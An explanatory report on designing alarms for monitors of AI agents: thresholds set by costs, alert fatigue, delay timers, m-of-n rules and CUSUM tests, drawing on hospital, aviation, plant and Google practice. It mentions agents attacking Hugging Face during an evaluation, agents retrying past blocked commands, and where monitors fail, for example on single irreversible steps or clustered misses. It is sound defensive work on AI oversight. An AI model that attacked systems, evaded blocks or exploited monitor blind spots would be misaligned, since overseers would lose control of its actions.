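In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability below which people do better without an automated aid. They compiled 35 results from published experiments, each comparing people who had an imperfect aid with people who did the task without one. A regression line through the results put this reliability at about 70%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so other differences between the experiments mattered at least as much.

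The figure is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) called the 2007 work an "informal meta-analysis" and repeated it more rigorously with 12 studies. They got a similar estimate of 65%, but with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. If the true figure is near the lower end of that range, an aid that is wrong more often than right could still help.

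Reliability here means the share of all the aid's outputs that are correct, including the times it correctly raises no alarm. It is a poor guide to monitors for rare events. The monitor in the previous section is 99.9% reliable, far above either estimate, yet its precision is low. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar cut-off in precision and found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and benefit.

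Rein and colleagues also ran into this problem in practice. The FAA wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, software that predicts when two aircraft will fly too close together, was accurate enough to put on more controllers' screens. The software's score was above their confidence interval when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the interval when they gave it none.

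Studies also disagree about whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Schuler describes an experiment in which people did worse at their other task with an aid that was 60% reliable and made only false alarms than with no aid. In another, student pilots using an aid that was 75% reliable did better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equal. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the aids' reliability and the comparisons differed, but they don't support a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses.

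### Measuring alert fatigue

Outside the laboratory, researchers often infer fatigue from the number of alerts people dismiss. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts to doctors, such as warnings about drug interactions. Only one review defined how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Many of the others reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. A doctor who dismisses a false alert has made the right decision, so a high override rate may show only that the alerts are bad.

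Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors wrongly dismissed drug-interaction alerts more often than other kinds, although these were not the alerts they dismissed most often overall. If fatigue were the cause, doctors should have dismissed every kind at similar rates. They may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were. Sending fewer alerts would not correct that, and it could leave real problems unflagged.

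Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A team monitoring AI agents could do this by inserting known unsafe runs into the review queue and tracking the share that reviewers catch.

Claims about security operations centres, where analysts review a company's intrusion alerts, need the same caution. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare the people who review agent alarms to these analysts. They write that the analysts are overwhelmed by thousands of alerts a day and that 71% experience burnout, but they give no source for the 71% figure. Burnout can have many causes besides false alarms, and a burnout rate doesn't measure how many real intrusions analysts miss. Their more useful point is that reviewing an agent's work takes expertise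 in the task. For example, a person checking whether an agent discriminated against a bank customer needs to understand banking compliance as well as how to sort alerts.

### When an alarm stops the work

If a monitor triggers a response automatically, nobody can ignore a false alarm, and it disrupts whoever was using the system. Wrongly blocking a command may just make an agent try once more, but wrongly pausing a training run can leave expensive computers idle and delay everyone who needs the result.

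In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI adopted a rule that falls between automatic stopping and ordinary review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the flag is false.

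Press accounts make the rule sound stricter than OpenAI's own word, "expected", which leaves room for judgement. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that staff are "required" to pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for them to do so immediately. Either way, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system detects a problem, so the rule does little to prevent harm that takes only minutes.

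The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue. This makes sense if a miss would do much more harm than a pause. Suppose the teams still think after 30 minutes that there is a 1% chance the flag is real. Pausing is the better choice if a miss would do more than 99 times as much harm as the pause.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For the more capable Astra, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies considerably between workloads.

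OpenAI pays for this monitoring even when no alarm is false, but false flags probably add to the cost because the system puts suspicious cases through further automated review before it pages anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. OpenAI's announcement gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot estimate how much work the pauses interrupt.

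### A threshold based on costs

A team can choose a threshold by comparing the expected cost of raising an alarm with the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose a monitor gives a run a certain score, and p is the probability that a run with that score is unsafe. An alarm is a mistake if the run is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake if the run is unsafe, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. The monitor should raise an alarm when silence costs more:

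p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a miss gives a condition on the odds that the run is unsafe:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

As in the previous section, these odds are the base-rate odds, b / (1 − b), multiplied by a likelihood ratio, here the one for the run's exact score. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when:

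likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − b) / b

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 run in 100,000 is unsafe. The threshold is (1 / 10,000) × 99,999, or about 10. A run that just reaches this threshold has about 1 chance in 10,000 of being unsafe. It is still worth an alarm, because 10,000 false alarms are no worse than the one miss they prevent.

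This likelihood ratio is taken at the threshold itself, because moving the threshold slightly affects only the runs with scores close to it. The 900 in the previous section was instead an average over every score high enough to raise an alarm.

The table below uses the company's million runs a day as an example. The middle row shows the monitor from the previous section, and the other two rows show invented settings of it. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10,000.

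| Threshold | False alarms a day | Unsafe runs caught, of 10 | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 8 | 7.4% | 20,100 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 11,000 |
| Loose | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% | 15,000 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 |

The middle setting is the cheapest, although more than 99% of its alarms are false. The strict setting has eight times the precision but costs almost twice as much, because it misses one more unsafe run a day. Loosening the threshold further is not worthwhile, because it adds 9,000 false alarms and prevents only half a miss on average.

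Low precision is not always acceptable, however. If a miss cost only 100 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 1,000 to justify an alarm. The strict setting would then be best, at 300 units a day. The middle setting would cost 1,100 units a day, more than the 1,000 with no monitor.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers, so one monitor may need a different threshold for each response. If needlessly pausing a run wastes 100 times as much as needlessly asking a person to review it, and a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough to justify a review, an automatic pause would need a ratio of 1,000. The harm attributed to a miss should also include only what an alarm could have prevented. Drew and colleagues' hospital was right to silence an alarm for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment, because missing that rhythm does no harm.

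The formula is exact, but teams have to guess its inputs. If a team overestimates the cost of a miss by a factor of ten, its threshold will be ten times too low. For rare events, an error in the base rate matters just as much. Converting scores into likelihood ratios also requires examples of unsafe runs, which are scarce. A team can at least repeat the calculation with its highest and lowest plausible estimates to see whether the best threshold changes.

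### When reviewers run out of time

The calculation assumes that every alarm receives a proper response and that the thousandth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first. Alarm fatigue makes both assumptions false. Suppose reviewers match their response rate to the monitor's precision, as most of Bliss's students did. They would stop 0.08 unsafe runs a day at the middle setting and about 0.6 at the strict setting. The strict setting is then better, though it still lets through more than nine of the ten unsafe runs. A team in this position would gain far more from getting reviewers to examine every alarm than from adjusting the threshold.

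Even reviewers who never tire can check only so many alarms in a day. If each alarm takes ten minutes, checking the 1,009 alarms a day at the middle setting would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Three people could check 144. If they took alarms in the order they arrived, they would reach about one in seven and catch, on average, 1.3 of the 9 real ones. At the strict setting, they could check all 108 alarms and catch 8 real ones.

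A team with a fixed number of reviewers should raise the threshold until the reviewers can handle all the alarms, or review the alarms in order of score, highest first. Ranking lets reviewers use spare time on quiet days to check lower-scoring alarms, but it works only if alarms can wait, because a reviewer who must respond within minutes cannot know whether a more suspicious run will arrive later in the day.

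The company can use the same figures to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 901 alarms and catches one more unsafe run, which saves 10,000 units, or about 11 per extra alarm. Raising the threshold makes the best use of too few reviewers, but if checking an alarm costs only 1 unit, including the reviewer's pay, the company should hire more reviewers and keep the lower threshold.

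Alerts can also overwhelm reviewers at peak times, even when the average workload is manageable. False alarms tend to cluster, and an attack that hijacks many agents at once would produce a surge of real ones. In ordinary review, a surge creates a backlog in which real alarms may wait too long. Under OpenAI's rule, if ten of the highest-priority alerts arrived together and the teams could clear only four in half an hour, they would instead be expected to pause the other six activities, even if all ten alerts were false. Pausing them is safer than letting them continue unchecked, but pressure to resume work could lead staff to clear alerts too quickly.

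## How do other fields stop momentary readings from raising alarms?

A team that raises its monitor's threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more real events. Engineers and hospitals often keep the threshold where it is and require more than one reading to cross it. Such a persistence rule raises an alarm only if the condition lasts or recurs within a window. It works well when harmless readings cross the threshold briefly and at random, while real problems last.

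### Delay timers and deadbands in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, a measurement that hovers near its limit can switch an alarm on and off many times a minute. Engineers call this chattering. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of four main causes of alarm overload, along with badly configured alarms, alarms that ignore related measurements, and faults that spread through connected equipment.

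Plants have two standard remedies for chattering, and both appear in the industry's main guides, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British handbook EEMUA 191. A delay timer holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. A deadband uses one limit to start the alarm and another to clear it. For example, a tank alarm might start when the tank is 90% full and clear only when the level falls below 85%. If the level wobbles around 90%, the operator gets one alarm instead of dozens. A deadband mainly removes duplicates, because it doesn't prevent the first alarm.

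In *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012) judge an alarm by its false-alarm rate, its missed-alarm rate and its average delay. They calculate all three for a simple threshold and for timers that delay the start or the end of an alarm.

The effect of a delay timer is easy to work out if the readings are independent. Suppose each reading has a probability p of crossing the limit, and let Eₙ be the average number of readings until n in a row have crossed it. The monitor first has to get n − 1 in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ readings, and then it takes one more. With probability p, that reading also crosses the limit and the alarm sounds. Otherwise the count restarts from zero. Therefore:

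Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p) × Eₙ, which simplifies to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / p

Suppose a harmless step crosses the threshold 1% of the time and a bad step 80% of the time. If one crossing is enough to raise an alarm, the mean wait for a false alarm is 100 steps. Requiring two crossings in a row raises that to 10,100 steps, and requiring three raises it to about 1,010,000. The mean wait for a true alarm rises only from 1.25 steps to 2.8 and then 4.8. Requiring three in a row therefore makes false alarms about 10,000 times rarer and delays detection by an average of 3.5 steps.

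The same formula applies to a timer that delays the end of an alarm. During a real problem, 20% of readings fall back below the limit, so an alarm that clears at the first normal reading would last only five readings on average. An alarm that clears only after three normal readings in a row would last an average of 155 readings. Once the problem is over, this alarm takes about three readings to clear instead of one.

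### Counting m out of n in radar

One missed reading resets a delay timer, which is a serious drawback if real events are intermittent. Radar has this problem because an antenna sweeping past an aircraft receives several echoes, any of which may be too weak to detect. Many radars therefore report a target when at least m of n echoes exceed a threshold, a method called binary integration. Process engineers have generalised delay timers in the same way.

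For independent readings, the probability that at least m of n cross the threshold is a sum over every count from m to n:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = m to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings from n. The table gives the results for a single window, using the same 1% and 80% as before.

| Rule | Alarm on a harmless window | Alarm on a bad window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 80% |
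| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 51% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 74% |

The 3-of-5 rule catches far more bad windows than the 3-of-3 rule, partly because it uses two extra readings. A rule that needed three in a row anywhere among five readings would catch 72% of bad windows. Allowing gaps between the three raises that to 94%.

When a monitor runs continuously and checks a new window at every step, the 3-of-5 rule raises a false alarm about once in 170,000 steps and takes an average of 3.8 steps to detect a real problem. It detects problems faster than the three-in-a-row rule but raises about six times as many false alarms.

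### Short delays in intensive care

Many hospital alarms end before anyone can respond. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) describes a study in which an observer sat in intensive-care rooms for 200 hours and logged 1,214 alarms. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. Staff acted on only 23% of the alarms, and 34% ended with nobody from the care team in the room.

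Görges calculated from the recorded durations that a 14-second delay would remove 51% of the alarms that staff had not acted on, and a 19-second delay 67%. He also proposed detecting routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing their airway, which had set off 152 of the unneeded ventilator alarms. Combining this detection with the 19-second delay would reduce the alarms that staff had not acted on from 934 to 274. The delay accounts for nearly all of that reduction, since it would leave about 307 on its own.

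However, an alarm that got no response was not necessarily false. A nurse may have seen that the patient was already recovering, or nobody may have been free to come. The 19-second delay would also have postponed or silenced 77 useful alarms, whose causes staff had fixed before the sound stopped. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, thought a delay might be safe if certain alarms still sounded at once, such as those for a stopped heart (asystole) or stopped breathing.

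Larger datasets show similar reductions. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) of the US Food and Drug Administration simulated low-oxygen alarms on the records of 962 intensive-care patients. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. The share of alarms in which oxygen returned above the limit within a minute dropped from 71% to 27%, so a larger proportion of the remaining alarms marked a lasting fall.

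That comparison changed the limit and the delay together. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* estimates the effect of each separately, using 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients. At a limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds would cut alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Keeping the 20-second delay and lowering the limit to 83% would cut them to 1.9. However, a patient's oxygen could then fall lower before an alarm sounded.

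All these reductions come from replaying old recordings, so they don't show how a delay would affect patients. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that another ten seconds of delay could remove 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but calls these figures "hypothetical maximums". Lansdowne and colleagues warn that longer delays bring diminishing returns and may slow the response to real events.

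Some monitors adjust how long they wait before sounding an alarm to the severity of the reading. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a "Smart Alarm Delay" that depends on how far and for how long a measurement has passed its limit. A small dip in oxygen can last longer than a large one before the alarm sounds.

### Long and short windows at Google

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for staff who respond when an online service fails, explains more fully why a fixed delay works badly. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which a complete outage would use up in 43 minutes.

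A simple rule might raise an alert whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes. Staff could then get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all, and still meet the service's reliability target. Requiring the errors to last an hour would remove many of these alerts, but staff wouldn't be alerted to a complete outage until it had lasted an hour and used 140% of the monthly error budget. The timer also restarts whenever the service recovers. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers an alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly budget.

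Google instead recommends measuring how fast the service is using its budget. One of its rules pages an engineer if errors average more than 1.44% over the past hour, which means the service has used 2% of its monthly budget in that hour. The worse the failure, the sooner the average passes this level:

time to alert = 60 minutes × 1.44% / error rate

A complete outage triggers the rule in about 52 seconds, a 15% error rate in just under 6 minutes, and a 2% error rate in 43 minutes. To catch slower problems, Google also pages an engineer when errors exceed a lower limit over a six-hour window. Errors that stay below both limits but would use a tenth of the budget in three days only create a ticket, which can wait until the next working day.

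An hourly average of the error rate stays high long after the service recovers. Google therefore pairs each long window with a short one, a twelfth of its length, and the alert sounds only while the error rate is above the limit in both. The one-hour window shows that the problem is serious, and the five-minute window shows that it is still happening. After a ten-minute burst of errors, the paired rule stops the alert about five minutes after the errors end, whereas the hourly average alone would keep it going for an hour.

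These rules need plenty of data. A service that gets ten requests an hour is allowed about seven failures a month, so a single failed request uses 13.9% of its budget and immediately triggers a page. Google suggests pooling several small services that tend to fail together, or sending artificial requests to get more readings. But pooling can hide the complete failure of one small service, and artificial requests can succeed while real users get errors. An AI monitor that checks each agent run separately has a similar problem, because a run may contain only a few relevant steps.

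### Cross-checking several signals

A monitor can also confirm a reading by checking a different signal at the same moment, which avoids some of the delay. For example, a loose electrode can make it look as if a patient's heart has stopped, but a heart monitor can rule this out if it still detects a pulse in the patient's arteries.

In *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, Clifford, Long and colleagues (2008) tested a program that used blood pressure to check 5,386 alarms for five dangerous heart rhythms. The program examined 20 seconds of the blood-pressure wave around each alarm. It cancelled the alarm if the wave was clean and normal and gave a heart rate that contradicted the alarm. This removed 60% of the false alarms.

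The reported false-alarm rate fell from 42.7% to 17.2%, but both figures are percentages of the original alarms. Of the alarms that remained, about 23% were false.

The check removed 93.5% of false alarms for a stopped heart but only 33% of those for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm. It also cancelled some true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, which doesn't always disturb the blood-pressure wave, but none for the other four rhythms. A monitor can safely use a second signal to cancel an alarm only if the real event would show up in that signal. The signal also has to be available, and about a third of the patients in intensive care had no sensor in an artery.

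In a larger comparison, the 2015 PhysioNet challenge, 38 teams wrote programs to identify false alarms for the same five rhythms. Each recording had two heart traces and up to two other signals, such as blood pressure or the pulse at a fingertip. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best real-time program kept 92% of true alarms and suppressed 88% of false ones. On the test set of 157 true and 343 false alarms, that would raise precision from 31% to about 78%.

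It would also silence about 13 alarms for life-threatening events. The program silenced about 24 false alarms for every true one, so it is worth using only if missing a real event is less than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The organisers' scoring treated a miss as five times as bad, which seems very low when the missed event could be a stopped heart.

In a second event, the organisers tested how much a short wait would help by giving the programs another 30 seconds of data after the alarm. With the extra data, one team's program kept 99% of true alarms, up from 94%, and suppressed 80% of false ones, up from 77%. Six of the nine leading teams scored higher, and the other three scored slightly lower. The second event used only half of the test recordings, so some of these changes may be due to the sample.

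Combining many programs helped only when the programs were good. An equal vote among all 38 teams' final entries scored 60 points, far below the real-time winner's 81. A vote among the best 13 scored 84, but the organisers chose that number using the test data, so the score is probably too high.

The extra signals can sometimes come from the same kind of sensor. Drew and colleagues reviewed alarms and could judge 94% of them from the seven available heart traces, without blood pressure or any other signal.

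### When false readings come in a row

The calculations for delay timers and m-of-n rules assumed that false readings are independent. Ignoring correlation between readings can make a persistence rule look thousands of times better than it is. Tulsyan and Gopaluni (2019) point out in *Univariate model-based deadband alarm design for nonlinear processes* that standard methods of alarm design assume uncorrelated data whose normal behaviour stays the same. They developed a way to set deadbands without those assumptions.

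Suppose each harmless step has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold overall, but a 50% chance if the previous step crossed it. The probability that three given steps in a row all cross is then 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the 0.0001% for independent steps.

The mean wait for a false alarm also shrinks, from 1,010,000 steps to about 800 under a rule that requires three alarming readings in a row. One in four bursts of false readings lasts at least three steps, so the rule suppresses three-quarters of the bursts. That is still useful, but far less than the 10,000-fold improvement calculated for independent steps.

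A false reading from a medical device can last more than two minutes. In *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, a wrist sensor that detects the pulse with green light raised three false alerts for cardiac arrest. They lasted 57, 120 and 139 seconds, so a 19-second delay would not have prevented any of them. The sensor's red and infrared signals still showed a pulse wave during these alerts, which suggests that checking the green signal against them might have prevented the alerts.

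*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* considers a wearable heart monitor with a false-positive rate of 4.7% per heartbeat, or about 4,700 false alarms a day. The paper estimates that requiring five suspicious beats in a row would reduce this by about 90%, to fewer than 500 a day. If the errors were independent, five false readings in a row would occur only about once every six weeks. The estimate is therefore plausible only if false readings cluster heavily, as expected when a patient's movement disturbs many beats in succession.

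The same thing can happen with an AI monitor. If a language model misreads the user's permission at the start of a run, it may flag every later step for the same reason, and three alarms in a row are then little more than one mistake repeated. A team can measure this by replaying harmless runs and counting how often three alarms in a row occur, rather than cubing the false alarm rate for one step.

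Misses can cluster too. If a monitor fails to recognise one step of an unusual attack, it will probably fail on the next, so a real event may never produce enough positive readings to satisfy the rule. The 94% detection rate for the 3-of-5 rule assumes that misses don't cluster.

### Events too short to confirm

A persistence rule also misses events that end before the window does. The PhysioNet challenge counted four seconds without a beat as a stopped heart, and five beats within 2.4 seconds could count as ventricular tachycardia. A 19-second delay would miss any such episode that ended sooner. If a monitor has 80% recall per step, a rule that requires three positive readings in a row catches 51% of events that last three steps, 72% of those that last five and 96% of those that last ten. It can catch an event of one or two steps only when false readings on neighbouring harmless steps complete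 the run of three.

A monitor can sometimes rightly ignore a short event, such as a brief fast heart rhythm that stops by itself and needs no treatment. But an AI agent can do lasting damage in a single step, for example by deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password, and later readings would come too late to prevent it.

Google has the same difficulty with services that promise 99.999% availability. A complete outage would use up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems collect their next measurement. Google advises limiting the damage in advance, because no alert would come in time. If engineers release a change to 1% of users first, a failure that affects all of those users takes 43 minutes to use up the budget, which leaves time to respond.

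### Using a persistence rule on AI agents

A persistence rule suits an AI monitor when harm builds up over several steps and people can still stop or undo it when the alarm sounds. An agent stuck in a loop fits, since a few more repetitions waste only a little computing time. An agent that gradually copies files to an unapproved server may also fit, if the first few files matter much less than the rest. The window should be measured in steps instead of seconds, because an agent may run several commands in a few seconds or wait an hour for one program to finish.

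A persistence rule also works well only if false readings are reasonably independent. In the earlier example of a company with a million 50-step runs a day, a monitor that raised an alarm at every suspicious step needed a false-positive rate of about one in 5.6 million steps for half its alarms to be real. If the rule required three suspicious steps in a row and the steps were independent, a rate of one in 175 would be enough. If each false reading made the next one 50% likely, the monitor would need a rate of about one in 670,000 with the rule and one in 2.8 million without it. The rule would then make the target only about four times easier to meet, and the target would still be extremely demanding.

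When false readings are strongly correlated, a second monitor with different evidence will usually help more than a longer wait. If a language model flags an agent's command as a leak, for example, another program can check whether the destination is public. A second language model that reads the same transcript is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The second check should be able to cancel an alarm only if it would detect a real event, as a blood pressure monitor would with ventricular tachycardia.

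Recall per step must also be high enough. If a monitor flags only 30% of bad steps, it needs an average of 51 bad steps to flag three in a row, which is longer than many runs. The 3-of-5 rule would catch only 16% of windows of five bad steps. A cumulative test, which adds up scores over time, can make better use of the weak evidence such a monitor gives at each step.

Irreversible actions need an exception to the persistence rule, like the one Pierson wanted for a stopped heart. The software can hold such an action after a single suspicious reading and apply the rule only to the decision to call a person. Anthropic's auto mode works roughly this way. It blocks a suspicious command at once but brings in the user only after three refusals in a row, which catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same obstacle, or twenty in a session, which catches one that runs harmless commands between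 the refused ones. This interrupts the user less often but doesn't lower the classifier's false-positive rate, so a false reading still blocks a legitimate command.

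## How do cumulative tests decide when the evidence is strong enough?

A cumulative test adds up how strongly each score indicates a problem and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. Many weak signs can therefore trigger it, even if none would cross a threshold alone. It uses more of the information than a persistence rule, which ignores a score just below the threshold and treats a score just above it the same as one far above it.

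Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's work. On harmless steps the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the agent goes wrong, the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation stays the same. The two curves overlap so much that 31% of bad steps score below 0.5, the midpoint, and 31% of harmless steps score above it. A single score is therefore weak evidence, but combining twenty can make the evidence strong.

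### Wald's test for a whole sequence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that decides which of two explanations better fits a sequence of readings. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which for these two bell curves is e^(x − 0.5) for a score of x. A bad step is 2.7 times as likely as a harmless one to produce a score of 1.5, while for a score of −0.5 the harmless step is 2.7 times as likely.

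If the scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. In this example, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is x − 0.5, which averages −0.5 on harmless steps and +0.5 on bad ones.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of these values. It stops with the verdict "bad" if the total reaches an upper limit and "harmless" if it reaches a lower one. To keep each kind of error below 1%, a team can set the limits at 4.6 and −4.6, because 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. The test then takes about 10 readings on average, whereas a test that fixes the number of readings in advance needs 22 for the same error rates. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of this field, recounts the 1948 proof that, if the readings are independent, no other test with the same error limits needs fewer of them on average, whichever explanation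 is true.

### Page's CUSUM

Wald's test assumes the steps are either all harmless or all bad, but an agent may work properly for 1,000 steps and then go wrong. By then the test would have stopped with the verdict "harmless". Removing the lower limit would not help much, because after 1,000 harmless steps the total would average −500, and it would take 1,000 bad steps just to bring it back to zero.

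In 1954, E. S. Page solved this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. His test, the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), updates a total W at each step t:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of step t)

The test raises an alarm when its running total, W_t, reaches a limit h. Suppose W starts at 0 and can't fall below 0, and the test subtracts 0.5 from each score before adding it. Scores of 0.4, −1.1, 0.9, 1.8, 0.2 and 1.5 then give W values of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.7, 1.4 and 2.4. Because W can't go negative, the two low scores at the start don't reduce the later totals.

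The CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of Wald's test, without its lower limit, at every step and raising an alarm when any copy reaches the threshold h. It doesn't require an estimate of when the trouble began, and the monitor stores only one number.

### How often it raises false alarms

A team that sets h = 10 can be sure of a mean time between false alarms of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000 steps. Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, proved the general result in 1971:

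mean time between false alarms ≥ e^h

On harmless data, a copy of Wald's test has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching h. The CUSUM starts one copy per step, so on average at most a share e^(−h) of the copies ever reach h. If the CUSUM restarts after each alarm, each alarm requires at least one separate copy to reach h, so there is at most one alarm per e^h steps on average.

The true figure is usually higher, because the total tends to jump past the limit and because copies started at neighbouring steps tend to succeed together. David Siegmund developed a more accurate approximation. Let d be the average change in the total per step, before applying the floor at zero, and let b = h + 1.166. For bell-shaped changes with a standard deviation of 1, the mean time to an alarm is about:

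(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

With h = 10, b is 11.166. On harmless steps d is −0.5, and the formula gives about 141,000 steps between false alarms, more than six times Lorden's minimum. Bartroff and Tartakovsky caution that Siegmund's approximations are accurate only when the two distributions are fairly close, as they are here.

### How long it takes to detect a real problem

During a real problem, the total rises on average by the mean log-likelihood ratio of a bad step. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It measures how much evidence one bad reading typically provides. In the example it is 0.5, so the total needs about 20 steps to climb from 0 to 10:

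detection delay ≈ h / KL

Siegmund's formula, with d = 0.5, gives almost the same answer, 20.3 steps. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, KL is half the square of the shift in the mean. So if a monitor's bad scores averaged 2 instead of 1, KL would be 2 and the delay at the same limit would be about 5 steps.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single score crosses a threshold needs a threshold of 4.34 to average the same 141,000 steps between false alarms. Only about 1 bad step in 2,400 scores that high, so the average delay is about 2,400 steps, over a hundred times as long as the CUSUM's. Requiring three high scores in a row lets the threshold drop to 2.07, which shortens the delay, but only to about 400 steps.

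The CUSUM's advantage over a single threshold grows as false alarms have to be rarer. If the team could accept one every 100 steps, the single threshold would take about 11 steps to detect the problem and a CUSUM about 6. Each tenfold increase in the time between false alarms adds only about 4.6 steps to the CUSUM's delay. When that time increases from 141,000 to 1.4 million steps, the CUSUM's delay rises from 20 to 25 steps, while the single threshold's rises from 2,400 to about 15,000.

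### What "optimal" means here

Lorden also showed that, when false alarms must be very rare, no test can have a delay much shorter than the CUSUM's. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all tests with at least a given mean time between false alarms, provided that its limit is set so that its own mean time equals that minimum.

The worst case here is the average delay when the timing of the change and the readings before it make that delay longest. For the CUSUM, this happens when the total is zero, so the 20 steps in the example are also a worst case. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes later work by Moustakides that interprets this measure as the right one when an adversary can watch the readings and choose when the change happens.

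The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the best test under another measure of delay. It adds together the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, while the CUSUM keeps only the largest. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) found in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is faster at detecting changes that come early and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is faster at detecting those that come late.

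Moustakides's proof assumes that the readings are independent, that the change lasts, and that the team knows the exact distribution of scores before and after the change. A monitored AI system will rarely meet all these conditions. Consecutive false readings, as in the previous section, make false alarms more frequent than the formulas predict.

Small errors in the assumed distribution also matter, because a test that is sensitive to small, lasting changes is just as sensitive to harmless ones. If harmless scores average 0.25 instead of 0, Siegmund's formula gives about 2,100 steps between false alarms for the cumulative test, instead of 141,000. The single threshold would be much less affected, with a false alarm about every 47,000 steps.

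### One very high score

Suppose a glitch gives one harmless step a score of 5, while the scores around it are ordinary. The single threshold of 4.34 raises a false alarm. The CUSUM's total rises by only 4.5, then falls back to zero over about nine steps of ordinary scores. The glitch sets off the alarm immediately only if the total had already reached 5.5, which is true on fewer than 1 in 200 harmless steps. If such glitches are common, a CUSUM avoids most of the false alarms they would cause.

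The same property delays detection when a problem is sudden and severe. The table compares the two tests for different shifts in the mean. Both average 141,000 steps between false alarms, and the CUSUM always uses x − 0.5, the formula for a shift to 1. The CUSUM's delays come from Siegmund's approximation, except the last, which was calculated directly.

| Mean score on bad steps | CUSUM delay (steps) | Single-threshold delay (steps) |
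|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,100 | 47,000 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 7 | 104 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

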